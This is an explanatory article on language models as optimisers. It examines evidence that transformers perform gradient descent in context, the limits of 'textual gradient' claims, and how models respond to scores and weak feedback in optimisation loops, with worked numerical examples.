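# Language models as optimisers: how they respond to weak feedback

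## What would it mean for a language model to follow a gradient?

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. These patterns are stored in its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed, or "frozen", once people start using the model. Everything else that shapes an answer is in the context, the text the model takes as input, which can include instructions, examples, earlier attempts and comments on those attempts. Changing the examples in the context changes the answers without changing the weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

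Around 2023, researchers began to use language models for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem that comes with a score. In OPRO (optimisation by prompting), the context contains past solutions, ordered by score, and a request for a better one. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a paper on robot control, recounts how FunSearch used a similar method on computer programs to get new results in graph theory and bin-packing. Scores in such systems often rise, and many of their builders describe this as gradient descent or hill climbing. Some use the term "textual gradient" for a written criticism that takes the place of a numerical gradient. How literally these terms apply depends on what a gradient is and which part of the system is supposed to follow it.

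### A hill with two coordinates

Suppose we want to find the pair of numbers that maximises f(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − 2(y + 1)². From the formula, we can see that the maximum is 0, at (3, −1), where both squares are zero. Optimisation methods are useful when we can't find the maximum this way, so we will pretend not to know where it is and start at (0, 0), where the score is −9 − 2 = −11.

The gradient lists, for each adjustable quantity, how fast the score rises or falls when that quantity changes slightly. Here the rate for x is −2(x − 3) and the rate for y is −4(y + 1), so the gradient at (0, 0) is (6, −4). This means that a tiny increase in x raises the score by about six times that increase, and a tiny increase in y lowers it by about four times that increase. Following the gradient means changing both numbers at once, in those proportions. With a step size of 0.1, x moves by 0.6 and y by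 −0.4, and the new point (0.6, −0.4) scores −6.48. The gradient there is (4.8, −2.4), and a second step with the same step size brings the score to about −3.95.

Machine learning usually tries to lower a number called the loss, so the procedure is called gradient descent. It repeatedly changes the adjustable quantities by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Maximising f is the same procedure with −f as the loss.

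Hill-climbing needs no gradient. The method tries a change near the current solution and keeps it only if the score improves. From (0, 0), a hill-climber might try (0.5, 0), which scores −8.25, and keep it. This trial shows that raising x helps, at least when y is 0, but gives no information about y. Finding a reason to lower y would take another evaluation, such as a trial of (0, 0.5), which scores −13.5. Li (2026) points out in *Greedy Is a Strong Default* that the rule leads to a local optimum, a point better than its neighbours but perhaps not the best there is. Most problems worth solving have many peaks, but the function f has only one, so this risk does not arise here.

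Hill-climbing is a method of black-box optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that one can evaluate but not inspect or differentiate. Guo and Bereyhi (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* that such a search calls for a language model when there are no gradients, when only a simulation can supply the objective, or when the constraints are hard to write down for a standard solver.

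An optimiser cannot work out which direction to move from the score −11 alone. A different hill, g(x, y) = −(x + 3)² − 2(y − 1)², also scores −11 at (0, 0), but its gradient there is (−6, 4), the exact opposite of the first hill's. The second score, −8.25 at (0.5, 0), rules out g, but many other hills still fit both scores, including one with its summit at (3, 1) instead of (3, −1).

An optimiser can estimate a direction from the differences between scores. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes a way of training models that evaluates the loss after two equal and opposite small changes and uses the difference to compute an update. On f, moving x by 0.1 either way gives −10.41 and −11.61. The difference of 1.2 over a distance of 0.2 gives a slope of 6, which is correct. However, these two evaluations give only one component of the gradient, so a problem with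 a thousand coordinates would need two thousand evaluations, unless the optimiser uses only the slope along a single direction.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, prove a general version of this point. A finite list of scores cannot determine the direction of improvement if the relation between solutions and scores can take any form. But if we assume that f is quadratic, six well-placed scores determine it completely. An optimiser that works from scores therefore needs assumptions about the shape of f. A language model has to get them from its context or from its prior knowledge, meaning what its weights encode about good solutions before any feedback arrives.

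### Fixed weights, changing context

A compact notation comes from Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, who compared language models with classical optimisers. They write the model's next attempt as

xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ)

where θ stands for the weights, cₖ for the context after k attempts, and q for the process that turns the two into a new attempt. An evaluator returns a signal yₖ₊₁, and the program around the model adds the attempt and the signal to the context, which becomes cₖ₊₁. The symbol θ carries no subscript because the weights never change during the run.

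By contrast, a classical black-box method uses an update rule to fold each new result into its own parameters, changing θₖ to θₖ₊₁, and keeps no written history. In CMA-ES, a well-known example, these parameters describe the centre, width and orientation of a cloud of trial points, and each score shifts the cloud.

Redko and colleagues conclude from the missing subscript that feedback can change a model's input but not how the model processes it. This is correct for the weights but a little hasty as a claim about behaviour, because q acts on the whole context at once. An early line such as "lower scores are better" can change what the model does with every number after it. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this well.

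### Who is doing the optimising?

People who say that a language model optimises may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

They may mean that the model's computation between context and answer amounts to an optimisation step. This is a claim about q, and it has some mathematical support. For instance, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved that one step of gradient descent is the best possible in-context learner for a very simple transformer with one linear layer (listed in the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, 2026).

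Saying that a language model follows a gradient may mean that a loop around the model optimises. In a propose-evaluate-revise loop, a program asks the model for a candidate, scores it, and returns the result to the model for another attempt. If the program also keeps the best candidate, the best score so far can never fall, even if the candidates are random. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing machine-learning research, shows that the best score can rise without the agent's attempts improving steadily. A later candidate beat the first valid one in 14 of 24 settings. But in the 23 settings where the agent continued after its best candidate, its final candidate scored worse than the best in 18 and matched it in the other 5.

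In HERO, a system by Fu and colleagues, the model never receives a score, so the system's improvement cannot come from the model following its scores. The model proposes several separate edits to a program, and the surrounding code tests combinations of these edits and keeps the best combination. They report faster progress and higher final scores than with methods that show the model its results.

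Or they may mean training, which literally uses gradient descent to change θ itself. *AdaMeZO* (2026) describes gradient-based algorithms such as Adam, which adjusts its steps using running averages of past gradients, as the backbone of training and fine-tuning. But a model trained by gradient descent need not perform gradient descent when it answers a question.

Some surveys draw these distinctions differently. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that change a system's state from methods that use more computation on an answer, and it counts prompts and external memory as state. Under this scheme, a frozen model with a growing notebook may be learning. Whether the weights change matters more for the question of gradients, because a training gradient acts on weights and a notebook has none.

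### How feedback can be weak

The gradient (6, −4) is better feedback than most of what a model gets. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) grades feedback using the example of a cup of coffee. "Too hot" is directional feedback because it indicates how the answer should change, though not by how much. A complaint that the temperature is not quite right identifies the attribute to change but not whether to heat or cool the coffee. A rating is scalar feedback, which consists of one number or a pass or fail mark, and it identifies neither the attribute nor the direction. Weak feedback is a broader term for any feedback that contains little about how to improve, and it can be weak in several ways at once.

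| Weakness | What it would look like on the hill f |
|---|---|
| Scalar | The optimiser gets −11 and nothing else. |
| Sparse | Only one attempt in ten gets a score. |
| Delayed | One score arrives after ten moves, for all ten together. |
| Vague | "One of the two numbers needs attention." |
| Noisy | The same point scores −11 on one measurement and −9 on the next. |
| Biased | The score favours large x, wherever the summit is. |

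In practice, a single message can combine different grades of feedback. Guo and Bereyhi have a model divide power among radio channels, and one of their templates reports the score of the last attempt, then suggests adjusting the solution "to balance levels". Those last three words hint at a direction, so the message gives more than a score, and any improvement after it could be due more to the hint than to the number.

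In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) argue that written feedback carries more information than numbers. A verdict that one of two candidates is better conveys at most one bit and omits the judge's reasons. They pass those reasons on and treat them as a cue about which direction to move in. They acknowledge that written feedback "is not a literal gradient" and has none of a gradient's guarantees.

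Authors use the term "first-order" in two senses. Nie and colleagues use it for feedback that gives a direction, as a gradient does. Fu and colleagues use it for any inference from past scores, even when the model has seen only bare numbers. OPRO, which shows the model a list of scored attempts, is therefore first-order by Fu and colleagues' definition, while *TextBFGS* (2026) classifies it as "zero-order". It is clearer to state whether the feedback gives a direction and whether the model sees past scores.

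### Four predictions

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn the metaphor into a claim that experiments can contradict, which they call the gradient hypothesis. It states that written feedback behaves like a gradient and can be passed back through a chain of steps, as calculus allows. Four of its consequences can be tested on almost any system.

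If a model follows a gradient, reversing the feedback should reverse its changes. In the worked example, a step from (0, 0) with the wrong sign goes to (−0.6, 0.4), where the score is −16.88. A reversal test flips or randomises the feedback to see whether the model's changes also flip or lose direction. Melcer and colleagues derive a version for prompts. If the gradient hypothesis holds, feedback based on wrong reference answers should produce clearly worse prompts than feedback based on right ones.

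Clearer or larger signals should cause larger changes. On the hill, the first step is 0.72 long, and the next, where the slope is gentler, is 0.54. This is the loosest of the four because the textual analogy doesn't define a step size, as Melcer and colleagues note, and Adam rescales its steps even in ordinary training. Still, a clear message about a serious fault should change an answer more than a hint about a minor one.

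A model that follows a gradient should keep new attempts near the best one so far, because a gradient is only reliable close to where it was measured. (Strictly, this describes hill-climbing. Gradient descent moves from the latest attempt, which is not the best one if it failed.) *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), an analysis of 72,000 candidates from 15 models, concludes that the effective models are "local refiners". Staying near is only weak evidence of following a gradient, since a model that merely copies also stays near. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that small code models, after seeing their own failed program, wrote a near-identical one in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they started afresh.

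Gains should accumulate beyond the resampling baseline, which is the best result from the same number of attempts made without feedback. This baseline is higher than one might expect. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent, of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. Any loop that allows eight attempts gets this gain, whatever its feedback contains. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate search systems with simpler methods, the simplest of which samples many programs independently from one prompt and keeps the best.

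The choice of comparison can reverse a result. For the smallest of three related models that Verma tested, retries with genuine test output solved 12.2 percentage points more of the tasks than a single attempt, but 6.1 points fewer than the same number of blind retries. For the largest model, with seven billion weights, the two kinds of retry did equally well. This is one author's work on small models and short coding exercises, so the finding may not carry over to stronger systems, but the comparison with blind retries is still the control to use when testing them.

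Other loops clearly outperform independent sampling. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) had a model design what a learning agent observes and what earns it a reward. On two grid-world tasks, independent designs succeeded 2.1 and 0.8 per cent of the time on average, while the best design from an evolutionary loop reached 97 and 76 per cent. Comparing an average with a best result favours the loop, but even the best of 30 independent designs fell far short. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) searched for programs that manage mobile networks and gave each method 64 proposals per run. The loops kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first proposals.

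Both of those loops keep good candidates as well as giving the model feedback, so their success doesn't show that the model used the feedback. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model got its true score after each one and 9.3 when it got no feedback. The score clearly helped, but it need not have given the model a direction for improvement, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another.

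### Rival accounts

Three other explanations compete with the gradient picture. The model may be recalling prior knowledge, in which case its weights already hold good solutions and feedback mostly gives it more chances to produce them; Li found that the first round of proposals brought most of the improvement on his tasks. The model may instead be doing Bayesian inference, treating its context as evidence about which task it faces and answering accordingly; *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) applies this explanation to models as optimisers. Or it may be imitating examples, continuing the pattern in its context so that a list of good attempts leads to another of the same kind.

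If reversing the scores also reverses the model's changes, that is evidence against pure recall, but it doesn't rule out Bayesian inference. A Bayesian reasoner who trusted the reversed scores would move in the wrong direction, just as a gradient follower would. However, once the Bayesian reasoner has enough evidence to identify the hill, it can go from (0, 0) to (3, −1) in one move, while a gradient follower with a small step size would need several.

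## Does a transformer carry out gradient descent when it reads examples?

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. People mean several things when they say a language model optimises, and the claim about the model's own computation has the most mathematical support. In 2022, researchers showed, with a derivation short enough to do by hand, that attention can exactly reproduce a step of gradient descent if the context contains solved examples of a simple numerical problem. Since then, researchers have mostly disagreed about whether anything similar happens in models trained on ordinary text.

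### What attention computes

A transformer turns its context into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). An attention layer then updates each vector using the vectors before it. It multiplies every vector by matrices of fixed weights to get three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with each earlier token's key, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Each dot product determines how much of that earlier token's value the layer adds.

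In a standard transformer, a function called softmax converts the dot products into positive weights that sum to one, so the layer adds a weighted average of the values. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value by the raw dot product. Most of the proofs concern linear attention.

### One prediction by two routes

Suppose the context contains two solved examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3 with no answer. The task is to find a rule of the form y = wx and apply it to 3. The rule y = 2x fits both examples and gives 6.

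For gradient descent, let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

The gradient is the sum of each example's error times its input, which is (w − 2)·1 + (2w − 4)·2. At a starting weight of 0, this is −2 − 8 = −10. A step of size 0.1 moves w to 1, so the prediction for the input 3 is 3, halfway from 0 to the right answer of 6.

For attention, we write the examples as the vectors (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0), where the zero replaces the missing answer. We then choose the layer's weights so that the key and the query are both the input, and the value is 0.1 times the answer.

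| Example | Query × key | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 2.4 |

The products sum to 3, the same prediction as before. With step size η, one step of gradient descent from w = 0 predicts (η Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x for a new input x, while the attention layer computes η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). These expressions differ only in where the brackets go, so the two predictions always match. Gradient descent works out the new w and then applies it to x, whereas the attention layer computes the prediction without working out w.

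The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). In their version, the layer also subtracts the new prediction for each example from its answer, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 2). A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5. A second step of gradient descent moves w from 1 to 1.5, which also gives a prediction of 4.5. Ten such layers can therefore do ten steps.

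Softmax breaks this match. It would turn the numbers 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the output would no longer be proportional to the query. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found a more elaborate construction that works in a standard transformer with softmax. It computes a gradient step on one example using a fixed number of layers, however many inputs the problem has. They also constructed weights for a different algorithm, which updates the exact solution one example at a time. A transformer can therefore implement several learning methods, but proving that suitable weights exist doesn't show which method it will learn in training.

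### What small networks learn

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten inputs per example. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best on average. On 10,000 new problems, the two methods' predictions agreed almost perfectly. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights approximately matched the hand-built ones. When the inputs were larger than those used in training, both methods got worse by the same amount. This shared decline is better evidence than agreement on familiar problems, where any good method would give similar answers.

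Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that if the inputs and the true coefficients come from standard bell-curve distributions, such a layer achieves its lowest average error by performing one step of gradient descent from zero. The distribution of problems determines the step size. They add that Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that training by an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, reaches this optimum.

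An extension of the theorem weakens it as evidence of optimisation. Even when the answers come from a random neural network instead of a linear rule, the best layer still performs one step of gradient descent on a linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the answers. If so, the layer performs a gradient step because a network this small can't do anything better.

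Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that when some inputs vary more than others, the best layer performs a preconditioned gradient step. Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that steep and shallow directions each get a suitable step. For example, the two-coordinate hill f has a gradient of (6, −4) at (0, 0) and curves twice as sharply in y as in x. Dividing the components by their curvatures, 2 and 4, gives (3, −1), a step straight to the summit.

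The proofs get weaker as networks get deeper. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues show that, among weights of a restricted form, the best ones perform two steps of gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they show that weights performing several preconditioned steps are a critical point, meaning that the gradient of the training loss is zero there. This doesn't prove that those weights are the best solution or that training reaches them, although a three-layer network in their experiments did end up with weights of the predicted form. Von Oswald and colleagues found that five-layer networks did better than five plain steps of gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to even out the curvature.

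Standard transformers behave differently. Akyürek and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on problems with eight inputs and compared their answers with those of textbook methods. The one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which keeps the coefficients small. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which solves for the best coefficients directly and would answer 6 in the worked example. A long run of gradient descent from zero also ends at the least-squares solution, so a deep network could still be running gradient descent, but its answers are no particular evidence that it is.

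Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to recover particular quantities from the model's internal vectors. The probes could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the coefficients from around layer 12. This suggests that the model computes something like a solution to the regression problem. However, gradient descent and least squares both use the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, so finding it doesn't show which of them the model performs.

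### The Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, as Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) summarise it in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, the examples let the model pick out the right task from those it learned during training.

In linear regression, we can write the Bayesian answer down. Before seeing any examples, a Bayesian reasoner has a prior, a distribution over the values that w might take. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero and the answers contain random noise, the best estimate is

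w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. This is ridge regression with a particular setting. The two examples above give w = 10/(5 + λ). With no noise, λ is 0 and the prediction for the input 3 is 6. With λ = 1, it is 5. With λ = 5, it is 3, the same as after one gradient step. A single prediction therefore cannot tell us which account is right.

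Akyürek and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by varying the noise and the spread of the true coefficients. For every ratio of the two, the version of ridge regression that best matched the transformer was the one that Bayesian statistics prescribes. The account predicts this result, but the training also makes it likely. The researchers trained their models to minimise squared error, and the Bayesian answer is by definition the one with the lowest expected squared error. Any network that is large enough and trains well should therefore end up close to that answer, whatever method it uses to compute it.

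The two accounts are also compatible. The proof by Mahankali and colleagues shows that training pushes a one-layer network towards the Bayesian answer. The network can't compute that answer exactly, because doing so requires inverting a matrix, which a single linear layer cannot do. One step of gradient descent is as close as it can get. In this setting, the Bayesian account describes the answer that training rewards, and gradient descent is how a very small network approximates it.

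The answer may be less simple when the training tasks are more varied. Shen and colleagues cite work by Raventós and colleagues that links the diversity of training tasks to the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning.

### From toy problems to language models

These experiments differ from the ordinary use of a language model. The results agreed most closely with gradient descent when the network used linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues found weaker agreement with softmax. The data are synthetic, and the main construction puts each example's input and answer in a single vector. When they put inputs and answers in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to join them in its first layer and do one gradient step in its second, but they managed to train this network only with softmax in the first layer.

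These networks differ from language models most in their training. The researchers trained them on the same kind of problem they later tested them on, whereas a language model trains on general text and gains its ability to learn from examples as a by-product. The post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects on these grounds that the paper by von Oswald and colleagues doesn't explain models like GPT. The paper is fairly cautious about this, and lists small transformers and simple regression problems among its limits.

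Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built matrices are far sparser than those in real models. To match the construction, LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in its key and query matrices to be zero, and it has nowhere near that many. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. A better objection from Shen and colleagues is that the construction divides the step by the number of examples. This number changes from one context to the next, so a model with fixed weights would have to get it from somewhere.

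### The claim for real models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a bolder claim. They argued that in-context learning in real language models is a kind of implicit fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples. They start from the attention formula and drop the softmax. The output then splits into a part that comes from the question and a part that comes from the examples, and they rewrite the sum as

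(W₀ + ΔW)q

where q is the query, W₀ is what the layer would apply with no examples, and ΔW is a sum of one term per example. A step of gradient descent also adds a sum of one term per example to a weight matrix. By analogy, they call the terms in ΔW "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct once the softmax is removed, but it does not show that ΔW is a gradient. A gradient is always the gradient of some loss, and the rewriting works for any weights, including random ones. Experiments are needed to test whether ΔW improves the model's answers as a training step would.

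Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in several ways, using two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six classification tasks. They gave each model up to 32 examples in its context. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example, and changed only the weights that produce keys and values.

- In-context learning got right about 86 per cent (smaller model) and 89 per cent (larger model) of the test questions that fine-tuning had corrected.
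- The two procedures changed the outputs of the attention layers in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger.
- The attention patterns under in-context learning were closer to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original model.

Their accuracy figures suggest a looser relationship. On SST2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent with no examples, 73.9 after fine-tuning and 92.7 with examples in context. If fine-tuning and in-context learning were the same procedure, their results should be closer. The high in-context accuracy also makes the first comparison less informative. On SST2, in-context learning correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected,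 but it also correctly answered about the same share of all questions. On some other tasks, the overlap was clearly greater than overall accuracy would explain.

### Untrained models score as well

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the smaller model. They also ran the same measurements on a model with random, untrained weights, a control that Dai and colleagues had left out. Such a model cannot learn from examples in its context, so any similarity between its "in-context learning" and its fine-tuning must have some other cause.

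Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the measure of direction. Dai and colleagues had scaled all vectors to the same length before subtracting them, which leaves part of the original vector in both differences and makes them look alike. Two unrelated random changes can therefore score 0.25 on this measure, more than either GPT model averaged. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

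On the corrected measure, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of five tasks. On SST2, for example, it scored 0.09 and the trained model scored 0.05. For attention patterns, the trained model was ahead on three tasks, by a wide margin on one (0.31 against 0.05), and slightly behind on the other two. This control removes most of the evidence based on layer outputs and some of the evidence based on attention patterns.

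Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the two procedures could be the same. When a model processes a context, information passes from earlier layers to later ones, but in fine-tuning, the gradient for an early layer depends on all the layers after it. In a single pass through the network, that information isn't available when the early layer would need it. The researchers tried a modified form of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction of the next word. This raised the average similarity of the outputs from 0.10 to 0.17. The scores were still low, and they suspect that side effects such as larger updates may explain part of the gain.

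### Order and output

Gradient descent on a batch adds up the contributions of the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues used this to test LLaMa-7B. They gave the model eight examples from AGNews, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, in ten different orders, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in different orders. Order mattered much more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning.

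Deutch and colleagues reply that this rules out only gradient descent on the whole batch at once. If gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, their order can matter. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 5), two steps of size 0.1 bring w to 1.12 in this order and to 1.10 in the other. Shen and colleagues tested variants that process a few examples at a time, and in-context learning was still more sensitive to order than these variants were. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the examples, measuring every 20 passes, and report that order mattered less as training went on. A single pass, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, would have been a fairer comparison.

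The other tests by Shen and colleagues do not depend on the order of the examples. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with the ten most probable after fine-tuning, using four classification datasets and between one and eight examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, where an implicit inner model might sit, gave a similar gap.

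Fine-tuning also needed far more data. The fine-tuned model got 42 per cent of AGNews questions right with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512, an accuracy that Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to that of in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that a model learning in context uses the examples to recognise the task and then relies on its prior knowledge. This is close to the Bayesian account, which they did not test directly.

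These tests on language models all date from before 2025 and used models with at most seven billion weights, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They count against the claim that in-context learning in those models is the same as fine-tuning the model on its examples. They don't rule out the weaker claim that some part of the network contains a small implicit model and runs gradient descent on it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights for such a model.

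### Context as a change of weights

More recently, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea that context acts like a change of weights. In *Learning without training*, they compare a model that has examples in its context with one that has no examples but different weights. In a simplified linear setting, they calculate the weights the second model needs to give the same answer as the first. The change from the original weights is exactly one step of gradient descent on the full set of examples. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a starting weight of 0 and a step of 0.1, their formula again predicts 3 for the input 3.

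This result helps with a question that Redko and colleagues left open. They concluded that feedback can change a frozen model's input but not how the model processes it. In the linear setting, there is no real difference between the two, because a fixed layer with examples in its context gives the same answer as a changed layer without them.

The exact match with gradient descent holds only in the simplified setting. The formula for the changed weights also includes a factor that depends on the question, so each question has its own set of implied weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all questions. Describing a context's effect as a change of weights does not show that the change is an improvement. The same description fits misleading examples, which also change a model's answers.

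*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends this analysis and notes that a more general form of its theorem covers the effect of any part of the context. In principle, researchers could use this to study feedback by calculating the weight change that corresponds to a single comment or score. They would still have to check whether that change points towards better answers.

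### Labels and scores

All of these results involve examples with correct answers, which are a much stronger signal than scores. Each term in the gradient has the form (wx − y)x, where wx − y is the signed error. A labelled example therefore shows whether the current prediction is too high or too low, and by how much. A score doesn't show this, as with the two hills that have the same score but opposite gradients. At w = 0, the loss is 10 whether the answers are 2 and 4 or −2 and −4, but the gradient changes sign.

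Each additional score helps, but less than an additional example would. If the rule has the form y = wx, the single example (1, 2) shows that w is 2. Suppose a model instead gets two scored attempts, w = 0 with a loss of 10 and w = 1 with a loss of 2.5. Even if the loss is known to be quadratic with a minimum of zero, both w = 2 and w = 2/3 fit these scores, and they predict 6 and 2 respectively for the input 3.

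The attention layer in the derivation builds its values from the correct answers, so it could not use a context like this, which doesn't include them. None of these theorems shows that a transformer instead learns to estimate a direction from the differences between scores.

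## When a model sees scores for its own attempts, do the scores steer it?

In a propose-evaluate-revise loop, the context usually contains the model's own scored attempts rather than correct answers. Several research groups report that models use these scores to improve. But in October 2026, researchers found that their model improved almost as much when they reversed the scores.

### Optimisation by prompting

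An early loop of this kind is OPRO, a method from 2023 that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. They used it mainly to search for instructions that help a second model answer questions. Each round has four steps:

1. The program writes a prompt containing a few sample questions and the 20 best instructions so far, each with its score, in order from worst to best.
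2. The prompt asks the model for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The model answers eight times, which gives eight new instructions.
3. A second model tries each new instruction on a set of training questions. The share it answers correctly becomes the instruction's score.
4. The program adds the new instructions to the list and starts again with the best 20.

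On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search began with "Let's solve the problem", which had a training accuracy of about 60 per cent. The best instruction it found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2 per cent on the test questions, compared with 71.8 per cent for "Let's think step by step", an instruction from earlier research. When GPT-4 proposed the instructions instead of Google's PaLM 2, the best one scored 74.5 per cent.

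Yang and colleagues also tested models on two small mathematical problems and concluded that the models found the right direction from past attempts alone. In the first, a model had to find the slope and intercept of a line. GPT-4 tried 17 different pairs on average when the answer lay near the middle of the range where the search started, and 116 when it lay farthest away. It made progress, but slowly, since six well-placed scores would be enough to work out the answer if the score is the line's squared error, as is usual, which is quadratic in the slope and intercept. The second problem was to find the shortest route through a set of cities. GPT-4 solved all five ten-city cases and none of the 50-city ones, where its routes were 11 per cent too long on average, slightly worse than those of a simple hand-designed method.

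### Other reasons for a rising curve

In all of these experiments, the score rose as the model made more attempts, which can happen even if the model doesn't use the scores.

Suppose a model gets no feedback, and its attempts are equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100. The expected best score after n attempts is 100n/(n + 1), which is 50 after one attempt, 80 after four and about 91 after ten. On a graph, these values look like learning that gradually levels off.

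Selection can raise the average score of new attempts as well as the best score. For example, a program might show a model the 20 best attempts so far with their scores, and the model might copy one at random with a small random change. If half the changes help and half hurt, the new attempts are on average about as good as those on the list. But the program keeps mostly the helpful changes, so the list improves and later attempts improve with it. Deleting the scores from the prompt would not affect this improvement. OPRO selects attempts in this way, so its rising curves do not show whether the model used the scores.

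Past attempts can also be useful without their scores, because a model that sees them can avoid repeating them. In tasks with several steps, the record of an attempt often includes the result of each action, which is itself feedback. To isolate the effect of the scores, researchers have to change them while keeping the attempts, or at least the rule for selecting them, the same.

### Learning from "right" and "wrong"

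In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and changes its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. In-context reinforcement learning is when a model with fixed weights improves in a similar way by reading its past actions and rewards.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simple kind of score steers a model in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. In Banking77, one of their five tasks, a model has to name the category of a bank customer's query without a list of the 77 categories. The program replies in words that the answer is right or wrong, but doesn't give the correct category. The query, answer and reply then join the context, and the model gets a new query. This is a "bandit" problem because each answer earns its reward at once and doesn't affect the next query.

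The other tasks had between 6 and 150 categories. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 500 million to 72 billion weights. Each run lasted 5,000 or 10,000 queries, and the researchers measured accuracy on a separate set of 500 queries.

When the context contained the whole history, the models learned little. Llama's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2 to 10.4 per cent. But when the program kept only the correct answers and made the model's choices more random, accuracy rose from 15.2 to 64.8 per cent. Accuracy in these runs was unstable, with sudden drops that often reversed soon afterwards. Monea and colleagues made learning steadier on most tasks by giving the model a new random sample of about a tenth of its past correct answers for each query. With this method, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent on Banking77, compared with 86.2 per cent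 when its context was full of correctly labelled examples. All sizes of Qwen improved, although the smaller ones levelled off at lower accuracies.

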